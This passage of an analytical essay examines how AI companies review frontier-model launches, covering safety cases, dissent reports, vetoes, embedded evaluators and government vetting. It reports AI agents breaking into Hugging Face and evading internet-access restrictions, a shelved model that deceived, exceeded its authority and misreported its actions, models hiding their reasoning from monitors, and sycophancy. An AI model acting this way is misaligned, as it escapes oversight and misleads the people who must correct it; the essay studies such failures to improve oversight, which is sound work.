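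Meanwhile, a bad approval had become more damaging for OpenAI. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and it had just paused training of its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. GPT-6.1 Astra was not involved in the second incident. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also apologised on the day of the announcement for hacking Australian government websites. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards that a third party had approved.

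Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. This is plausible, since few people want an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports what it did. But it also means the case was a less demanding test of OpenAI's reviewers, because there were both safety and commercial reasons to cancel, whereas in April 2025 users liked the faulty model.

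The case shows that momentum does not always prevent a late stop. OpenAI stopped a frontier model shortly before launch, on the day before its annual developer conference, a natural occasion to promote a new product. Stopping may still get harder as commitments accumulate. This case does not rule that out, because several of the usual commitments were weak. For example, none of the coverage mentions a launch date that OpenAI had promised to customers.

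Anyone could make the momentum thesis fit any outcome by deciding afterwards that stopping must have been easy whenever a company stopped. A fairer test would estimate, before the decision is known, how hard it would be to stop. The thesis would be seriously weakened if companies regularly cancelled models that had waiting customers and an announced release date, when they had no good predecessor to offer and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's unease.

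OpenAI did not show the same restraint with its other releases. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity risk. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was also the company's first public model to reach the "high" level for speeding up the development of AI itself. OpenAI responded by widening its monitoring and tightening its filters. These decisions are consistent, because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for its behaviour rather than its capabilities, but shelving it did little to slow the release of more dangerous capabilities.

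### Meta's delay of Muse

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disclosed another delay on 15 September 2026. He wrote in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), that Meta had held back Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026) identifies Muse as the company's personal AI agent.

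There is much less evidence for this case than for GPT-6.1 Astra. Zuckerberg did not give the original launch date, explain what staff had found or name anyone who objected. He was also using the delay to answer Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called three days earlier for the industry to slow down. Zuckerberg replied that every company could already do so by itself, as Meta had. The delay may well have happened as he described, but a company can also call a delay a safety measure when the product wasn't ready.

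He gave two reasons to expect companies to be careful without being told to: people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and a company whose model causes harm faces significant liability. The first reason applies well to faults that annoy users but poorly to sycophancy, since the users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the sycophantic model. Liability could cover such cases, but only if someone can trace the harm to the model.

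### Doubts about the next models

In November 2026, doubts about future Anthropic and OpenAI launches became public before the companies had decided whether to go ahead. The story came from Axios, where *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources. Several other outlets carried it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, for example, repeats the claims and credits Axios, so it adds no independent evidence.

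According to those sources, both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it, which made them harder to monitor. Some employees thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

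Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but we can't infer from that number what share of employees agreed with them. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies, and worried people have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. Mills also didn't report that anyone had recorded these doubts in a formal review.

OpenAI replied by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a recent model.

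Six days later, Amodei gave more details of what was probably the same delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and the article is unlikely to have prompted it either, since Anthropic had already mentioned a delay to Axios. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

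Some coverage described the pretraining delay as a delayed release, which would make it a launch decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, but also that it had kept releasing models in recent months. The evidence for a pretraining delay is stronger because it includes dates and Amodei's own explanation.

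If the decision concerned pretraining, no final reviewer had to reject a finished model. Anthropic stopped before it had spent most of the money, when stopping should be easiest according to the momentum thesis. The harder test will come if the company finishes training the model while staff still have doubts and customers are expecting it.

By early December, there was no report that either company had approved one of the models that worried its staff. GPT-6.2 Astra came out a week before the Axios article, whose sources were talking about models still inside the companies. If one of those models is released, investigators will know that some people had doubts beforehand, which they rarely know after a failed launch. It would then be hard to attribute the approval to honest agreement, unless new tests or safeguards had resolved the doubts.

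### The decisions outsiders never hear about

Each of these cases became public for a specific reason. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update because its users had noticed the fault. Journalists learned about the Bard launch and the first GPT-4o launch from people who were unhappy with those launches. The companies confirmed or announced the more recent delays.

Suppose a company makes 100 launch decisions. It approves 80 sound models and 5 faulty ones, and stops the other 15 launches. Two of the faulty models cause a public failure, and the company announces three of the launches it stopped. Outsiders have accounts of only those five decisions. In that sample, the company stopped 60% of launches and every approval was a mistake, whereas across all 100 decisions it stopped 15% of launches and about 6% of its approvals were mistakes.

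Companies also have reasons to publicise restraint. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay, although a share price can rise for many reasons. On the same day, OpenAI published an essay calling for shared limits on AI development. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI cited its September pause in training as a safety decision made at "a real competitive cost". The pause may have set OpenAI back, but announcing it also helped the company argue that its competitors should accept the same limits.

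Altman's remark that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was the normal course of business would be informative if outsiders could check it. If such decisions are normal, OpenAI has probably stopped other models without announcing it. Those cases would be better evidence of how its reviewers behave without outside scrutiny.

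## Review procedures meant to counter deference and momentum

Most review procedures address only one fault, so a company has to know which fault it has or combine several procedures. Hiding earlier verdicts from reviewers, for example, is meant to counter deference and will do little for a company that launches because it has promised a date. Nobody appears to have tested any of these procedures on real AI launch decisions. The evidence comes from experiments, other industries and a few months of new practice at OpenAI.

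| Procedure | Fault it addresses | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written findings before discussion | Deference | Used elsewhere |
| Simultaneous voting | Deference | Used elsewhere |
| Junior reviewers first | Deference | Used elsewhere |
| Findings and doubts sent with the recommendation | Deference | Partly adopted by Anthropic |
| An assigned critic | Deference | OpenAI is introducing it for training runs |
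| Thresholds fixed in advance | Momentum | Adopted by several companies |
| A decision-maker new to the project | Momentum | Used elsewhere |
| A minimum review period | Momentum | Used elsewhere |
| A required safety case | Momentum | Adopted by Google DeepMind at higher thresholds and by OpenAI |
| Independent authority to stop | Weak incentives | Partly adopted by OpenAI |
| Internal audit of safety decisions | Weak incentives | Proposed |
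| Embedded outside evaluators | Weak incentives | Pilot at OpenAI |
| Mandatory government vetting | Weak incentives | Proposed |

### Writing findings down before anyone talks

The simplest protection against deference is for reviewers to write down their findings, and how likely they think the model is to be safe, before they discuss it. In the similar Delphi method, which RAND Corporation researchers developed in the 1950s, experts send in anonymous estimates, a coordinator circulates them with the reasons, and the experts then revise their own.

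Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, tallied the results of experiments on the Delphi method. It was more accurate than a simple average of individual estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties. Many participants were students answering general questions, so the results may not fully apply to specialists judging an AI model.

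Written findings can also help a company approve fewer unsafe models and more safe ones with the same reviewers. In the earlier example, where the last three of five reviewers deferred, the company approved 9% of unsafe models and 49% of safe ones. If the same five reviewers instead wrote their findings independently, and a final reviewer read them and approved only when at least four were favourable, the company would approve 3% of unsafe models and 53% of safe ones.

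Each note takes perhaps an hour to write, but the notes can easily become a formality. Reviewers can compare impressions before writing them down, or write something too vague to be proved wrong. Requiring a probability and a time stamp on each note makes both harder. Staff may also write less frankly if they expect a lawyer to read their notes later.

Simultaneous voting prevents reviewers from seeing each other's verdicts before giving their own. The FDA's panels became less unanimous after they adopted it, but there is only weak evidence that they recommended safer drugs. It takes almost no time, but it only works if several people share the decision. At OpenAI and Anthropic, one or two executives give final approval, so the people advising them would need to be the ones voting.

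Hearing from junior reviewers first keeps them from deferring to their managers, and AI companies already do something close to this. But the speaking order doesn't stop an executive with little time from accepting whatever the specialists recommend.

### Passing on evidence instead of verdicts

To address that problem, the executive needs to see more of what the specialists saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps in a related task. Its 80 participants approved or refused actions that an AI agent proposed, such as sending a file to an auditor. In one case the user had told the agent to send only summary totals, but the agent had built the file from raw invoice data several steps earlier. The request looked harmless unless the approver knew that history.

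Each participant saw one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
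| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last display contained only information from the log, but it combined the relevant steps in one statement with links to the evidence. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with this display than with the log. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference.

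The better displays also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how common unsafe requests are. If 1 in 100 were unsafe and people approved requests at the same rates as in the study, then in every 10,000 requests the fullest display would stop about 31 more unsafe ones than the short description, but also block about 580 more legitimate ones. The fullest display would then be worthwhile only if an unsafe approval did at least about 19 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

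The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and approving an agent's next step is much simpler than approving a model. The study still suggests that a company should make sure the evidence reaches the final reviewer before it works on how to summarise it. A summary can also hide a fault. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence display. Hossain and colleagues found in a separate test that the software that detects violations caught 89.2% of them, so an approver who relied on the display would have had no warning of the rest.

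### Assigned critics and real dissenters

A company can appoint someone to challenge the evidence that reaches the final reviewer, which may otherwise go unchallenged. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any such run continues. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member then writes a "dissent report", looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond before senior leaders review the case.

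The dissenter in this scheme has an assigned role, and experiments suggest that assigned critics are less useful than people who really disagree. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. In a related study by Nemeth's group, a devil's advocate led people to think of further reasons for what they already believed. People may find it easy to dismiss an objection when they know the speaker has to make it.

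An assigned critic can still be better than none. Schwenk (1990) pooled experiments on devil's advocacy and found that it led to better decisions than giving the decision-maker only an expert's recommendation. OpenAI's framework requires its leadership to see something close to such a recommendation. A launch critic can also do more than argue, for example by running a test the original team left out. The sensible compromise is to give the job to somebody who already has doubts, if anyone does.

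That person has to believe it is safe to speak. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Outsiders can't tell which account is fairer, but would-be dissenters at the company may conclude that speaking up is risky, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

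### Deciding in advance what would stop a launch

A company can protect itself from momentum by writing down, before it has results or a launch date, which results would stop the launch. In the earlier example, promises to customers raised the highest risk an executive would accept from 5% to 15%. If the 5% limit were binding, the model with a 10% risk would not launch.

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) provides the closest experimental evidence. Managers who launched a simulated product and then received bad results tended to stay committed to it even when they should have withdrawn it. The remedies that worked best were a stopping rule fixed in advance and a new decision-maker. The stakes were commercial and imaginary, but a launch reviewer faces a similar choice between continuing and stopping.

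AI companies have widely adopted policies with fixed limits, which METR describes as conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are not good enough. OpenAI's training guidelines add a newer kind of threshold. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether a model recognises when it is being tested and set specific levels that block further progress.

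Thresholds weaken when the people bound by them can also change them. NASA waived its constraint on the shuttle's seals six times in a row, and Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause. Some thresholds turn out to be badly chosen, so a company can't ban changes altogether, but it could require that a change made after the results arrive apply only to the next model.

A threshold also covers only what somebody thought to measure. OpenAI had no sycophancy scores for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so a sycophancy threshold could not have stopped it.

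### OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour

OpenAI addressed this gap after withdrawing the update. In May 2025, it committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour at each launch, and to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality faults as blocking concerns. It said it would block a launch based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.

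There is decent evidence that OpenAI kept the measurable part of the promise. Its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, included sycophancy results, which were better than GPT-4o's. In September 2026 the company blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, despite its greater capability, because of deception and a tendency to exceed its authority.

The harder part of the promise covers cases where testers are uneasy but the numbers look good. GPT-6.1 Astra was not such a case, because it had done badly on alignment tests. There appears to be no public example. OpenAI may have kept this part of the promise without saying so, since a company has little reason to announce that it held back a minor update because a few employees disliked it.

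The promise also doesn't specify how strong a qualitative signal has to be to stop a launch. If one tester's unease could stop any launch, the company would stop many sound ones. A workable rule might let any tester trigger a short, targeted investigation and block the launch until somebody answers the concern in writing. This would limit the delay but still require the people who wanted to launch to justify going ahead.

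### A new decision-maker and enough time

The other remedy that worked for Boulding and colleagues was to hand the decision to someone new. *Escalation at the Credit Limit* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) provides some evidence for this outside the laboratory. The study followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that those whose senior managers had changed were quicker to recognise and write off bad loans. New managers may have judged the loans more honestly, but they also had an interest in recording the losses early, while they could still blame their predecessors.

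A new reviewer at an AI company would have no spending decision to defend, but they would also know less about the model and might depend more on the staff's recommendation. Bringing one in to counter momentum could therefore increase deference. Choosing someone with the technical knowledge to question the testers, perhaps the head of a different research programme, would help. However, that person may be lenient if they expect to submit their own model to the same reviewers next month.

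A minimum review period preserves time for the final checks when earlier work overruns. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger must notify the authorities and generally wait 30 days before completing it. No AI company's published framework appears to set such a period for the final reviewer.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter et al., 2012) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff had disputed the data behind an earlier version of this finding, and the pattern could arise because difficult drugs may be more likely to reach a deadline. It is still consistent with reviewers settling open questions too quickly as time runs out.

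David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI, described a similar pressure after he resigned. In an essay quoted in Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and was not taking the care he thought necessary. OpenAI rejected this, saying that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

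A waiting period becomes a formality if the reviewer spends it on other work. It should therefore start when the last test result arrives and include a minimum amount of testing, because waiting longer would not by itself reveal a rare fault.

### Making the case for going ahead

Another way to counter momentum is to make stopping the default. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts does this by requiring anyone who wants to continue to show that the alert is false.

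This rule covers training, evaluations and some internal use of powerful models, not launch approvals. It requires extensive monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the covered models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If false alarms are common, tired staff may start to declare alerts false to keep work moving.

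The equivalent for a launch is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used the method before AI developers did. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model through our website will not help anyone carry out a major cyberattack". It divides that claim into smaller ones, perhaps that the safeguards block dangerous requests and that staff would notice a bypass within a day, and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer can then see which claim fails if a test turns out to be wrong.

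*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument a developer might make for a model's safety: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the developer's controls are strong enough to prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable. The fourth is a form of deference, and a company that uses it needs good evidence that the advisers don't share the model's faults.

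*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and that the same method could inform decisions about internal use. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its September guidelines called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and covered only reinforcement learning, not deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. The document does not specify whether the launch review includes a dissent report. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, so its involvement does not appear to be automatic.

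### The objection that safety cases confirm what people want to believe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the main objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Engineers asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give less attention to evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She thought engineers should instead look for ways the system could cause harm. She also pointed out that there was little systematic evidence that safety cases made industries safer.

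The Nimrod's safety case can support arguments for or against relying on safety cases. The organisations involved tended to assume that the aircraft was safe, as critics of safety cases would expect, but Haddon-Cave thought a proper safety case would have prevented the accident.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the safety case alongside a "risk case", in which somebody argues that the system is dangerous, much as a court hears both sides. OpenAI's dissent report is a version of this. Such dissent helps only if the dissenter has enough time and computing power to find new evidence, because a critic who can only comment on the safety team's results will miss what the team missed.

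In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so reviewers will have to use judgement while under strong pressure to continue. He expects dangerous models to go ahead "with a stamp of approval". He would prefer immediate limits on AI development, partly because there are risks besides dangerous deployment, such as the theft of a model that the company never releases.

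This is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof, but a weaker reason to go without one. An executive who has no written argument also has to rely on judgement, and nobody can check that judgement afterwards. thezvi takes roughly this position on OpenAI's guidelines, doubting that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model but considering them much better than current practice.

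### Giving someone else the power to stop

None of these procedures helps much if the person who applies them will suffer for stopping a launch. NASA faced this problem again after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch. Engineers worried about the damage, but the investigation board found that the burden was on them to prove the shuttle was unsafe, as it had been on Thiokol's engineers in 1986.

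The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, decide on every waiver and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs. NASA set up such an authority, but within a few years replaced it with an arrangement that worked mainly through the engineering departments of its centres.

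The new system faced a test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety declared the shuttle Discovery "no-go" because foam might come off parts of its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle were damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

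The objections reached the person who made the decision, which had not happened with Challenger. But the two officials could not stop the launch by themselves, and they accepted the decision because the crew had a way out. One safe flight is also very weak evidence that Griffin had judged the risk correctly.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is the body at OpenAI that most resembles an independent authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had used its power to delay releases. If so, the power is more than a formality. But OpenAI says the company's leadership briefs the committee on major releases, so the committee may depend for information on the people it is supposed to check.

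The September guidelines let three senior people veto training runs: the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. According to 卜, the leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. thezvi would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that a risky step should need approval from every group in the process, because the framework treats decisions to proceed too much like decisions to halt.

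Extra vetoes catch more unsafe models only if the people holding them reach their own findings, so it also matters whom they report to. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. The company argued that this would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in launch decisions, which could well be true. But it also gives them a manager who is responsible for research progress, which is the conflict the Columbia board wanted to avoid.

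The following month, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had distributed the Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders reported to the head of safety.

### Auditors and outside evaluators

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed that internal auditors, independent of senior management, examine whether a company's risk management works and report directly to the board. Internal auditors don't decide whether to launch, but they could check, for example, whether reviewers had read the evidence or whether managers had removed objections from a draft. Staff could also bring concerns to them.

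Schuett acknowledged that internal audit slows work, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. An audit also easily becomes a check on paperwork. An auditor who confirmed that the Nimrod safety case had all the required signatures would have missed the problem.

Outside evaluators depend less on the company for their careers than employees do. In September 2026, Anthropic and then Altman promised embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the four organisations can use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including model versions from different stages of training, source code and monitoring systems. Its author, thezvi, thinks highly of the four but considers this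 access well short of what Altman promised.

Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about whether a model might secretly work against its developers:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information it learned only from talking to employees unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

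These terms make it harder to hide a bad result, but the evaluators have no power to stop anything. Their first assessments cover training and internal use, and a four-month project will probably finish after some launches it could have informed. They would help a final reviewer most by sending their evidence before the decision, even if it is unfinished.

OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord of 29 September. Six technology companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company faces no legal penalty under it for dropping its auditor.

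### Vetting before release

A compulsory outside check would be harder to abandon. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that the United States should require an independent safety judgement on each frontier model before its release. OpenAI now supports federal regulation in principle. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, though these would not necessarily involve vetting each model.

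The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do the vetting. It could use classified information more easily than a private firm, but its budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million a year. Government agencies can also be slow, and a president could use the vetting for political ends. Sexton considers the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline an example of how unpredictable decisions can be without a settled process.

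The other option is for the government to license private auditors. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. Because developers would pay the auditors, the auditors might approve models without proper scrutiny. Sexton also notes that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a release whether to block the model.

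Either option adds another approval to the sequence. If the vetting body runs its own tests, it can catch faults the company missed. If it mostly reads the company's safety case, it may repeat the company's mistakes, and the company's final reviewer may be less careful because an outsider will also check. The rules could reduce these problems by requiring the company to finish and record its own decision first, and the vetting body to run some tests the company did not choose.

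### A launch review that combines these measures

The procedure below combines the measures above. No company is known to use it, and nobody has tested it. It keeps one final reviewer because adding vetoes would block many safe models. It relies on the order of the steps to keep findings independent.

| Step | What the final reviewer receives | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the company announces a date | The planned tests, the results that would block the launch, and an estimate of the loss ratio | The reviewer's agreement to these terms; any later change applies only to the next model |
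| 2. During testing | Nothing yet | Each tester's finding and estimated chance that the model is unsafe, written before seeing anyone else's |
| 3. After testing | The testers' notes, the amount of testing they completed, and a list of faults the tests could not have detected | The reviewer's own first estimate and the reasons for it |
| 4. Argument | The safety case, a risk case by someone with real doubts, and the team's replies | Every objection that remains unanswered |
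| 5. Decision | The safety team's recommendation, which the reviewer has not seen until now | A second estimate, the verdict, and a reply to each remaining objection |
| 6. Before release | A plan for monitoring and withdrawal | The name of the person who can withdraw the model, and the signs that would require it |

The final reviewer should have had no part in approving spending on the model. Before launch, a board committee would receive the complete record and could stop the release. An internal auditor would later compare the reviewer's estimates with what happened. If the reviewer always revises their estimates to match the recommendation, they are probably adding little.

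An update meant to be subtle can still cause problems, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 did, but a company would be tempted to exempt small updates because these procedures take time. For such updates, it could instead shorten the safety case and the risk case but keep the testers' notes and the reviewer's two estimates, which take little time.

In the earlier illustration of that update, the testers' unease and the good A/B test together implied a 27% chance of sycophancy, while someone who trusted the A/B test too much would have estimated 11%. If the company had set a loss ratio of 5 in advance, it would have launched only if the chance was below about 17%, so it would have stopped the update at 27% and released it at 11%. This review might not have prevented the mistake, because the final reviewer could still have estimated 11%. But they would have had to write down why they trusted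 the A/B test, and a colleague could have pointed out that OpenAI had trained the model on the same kind of ratings.
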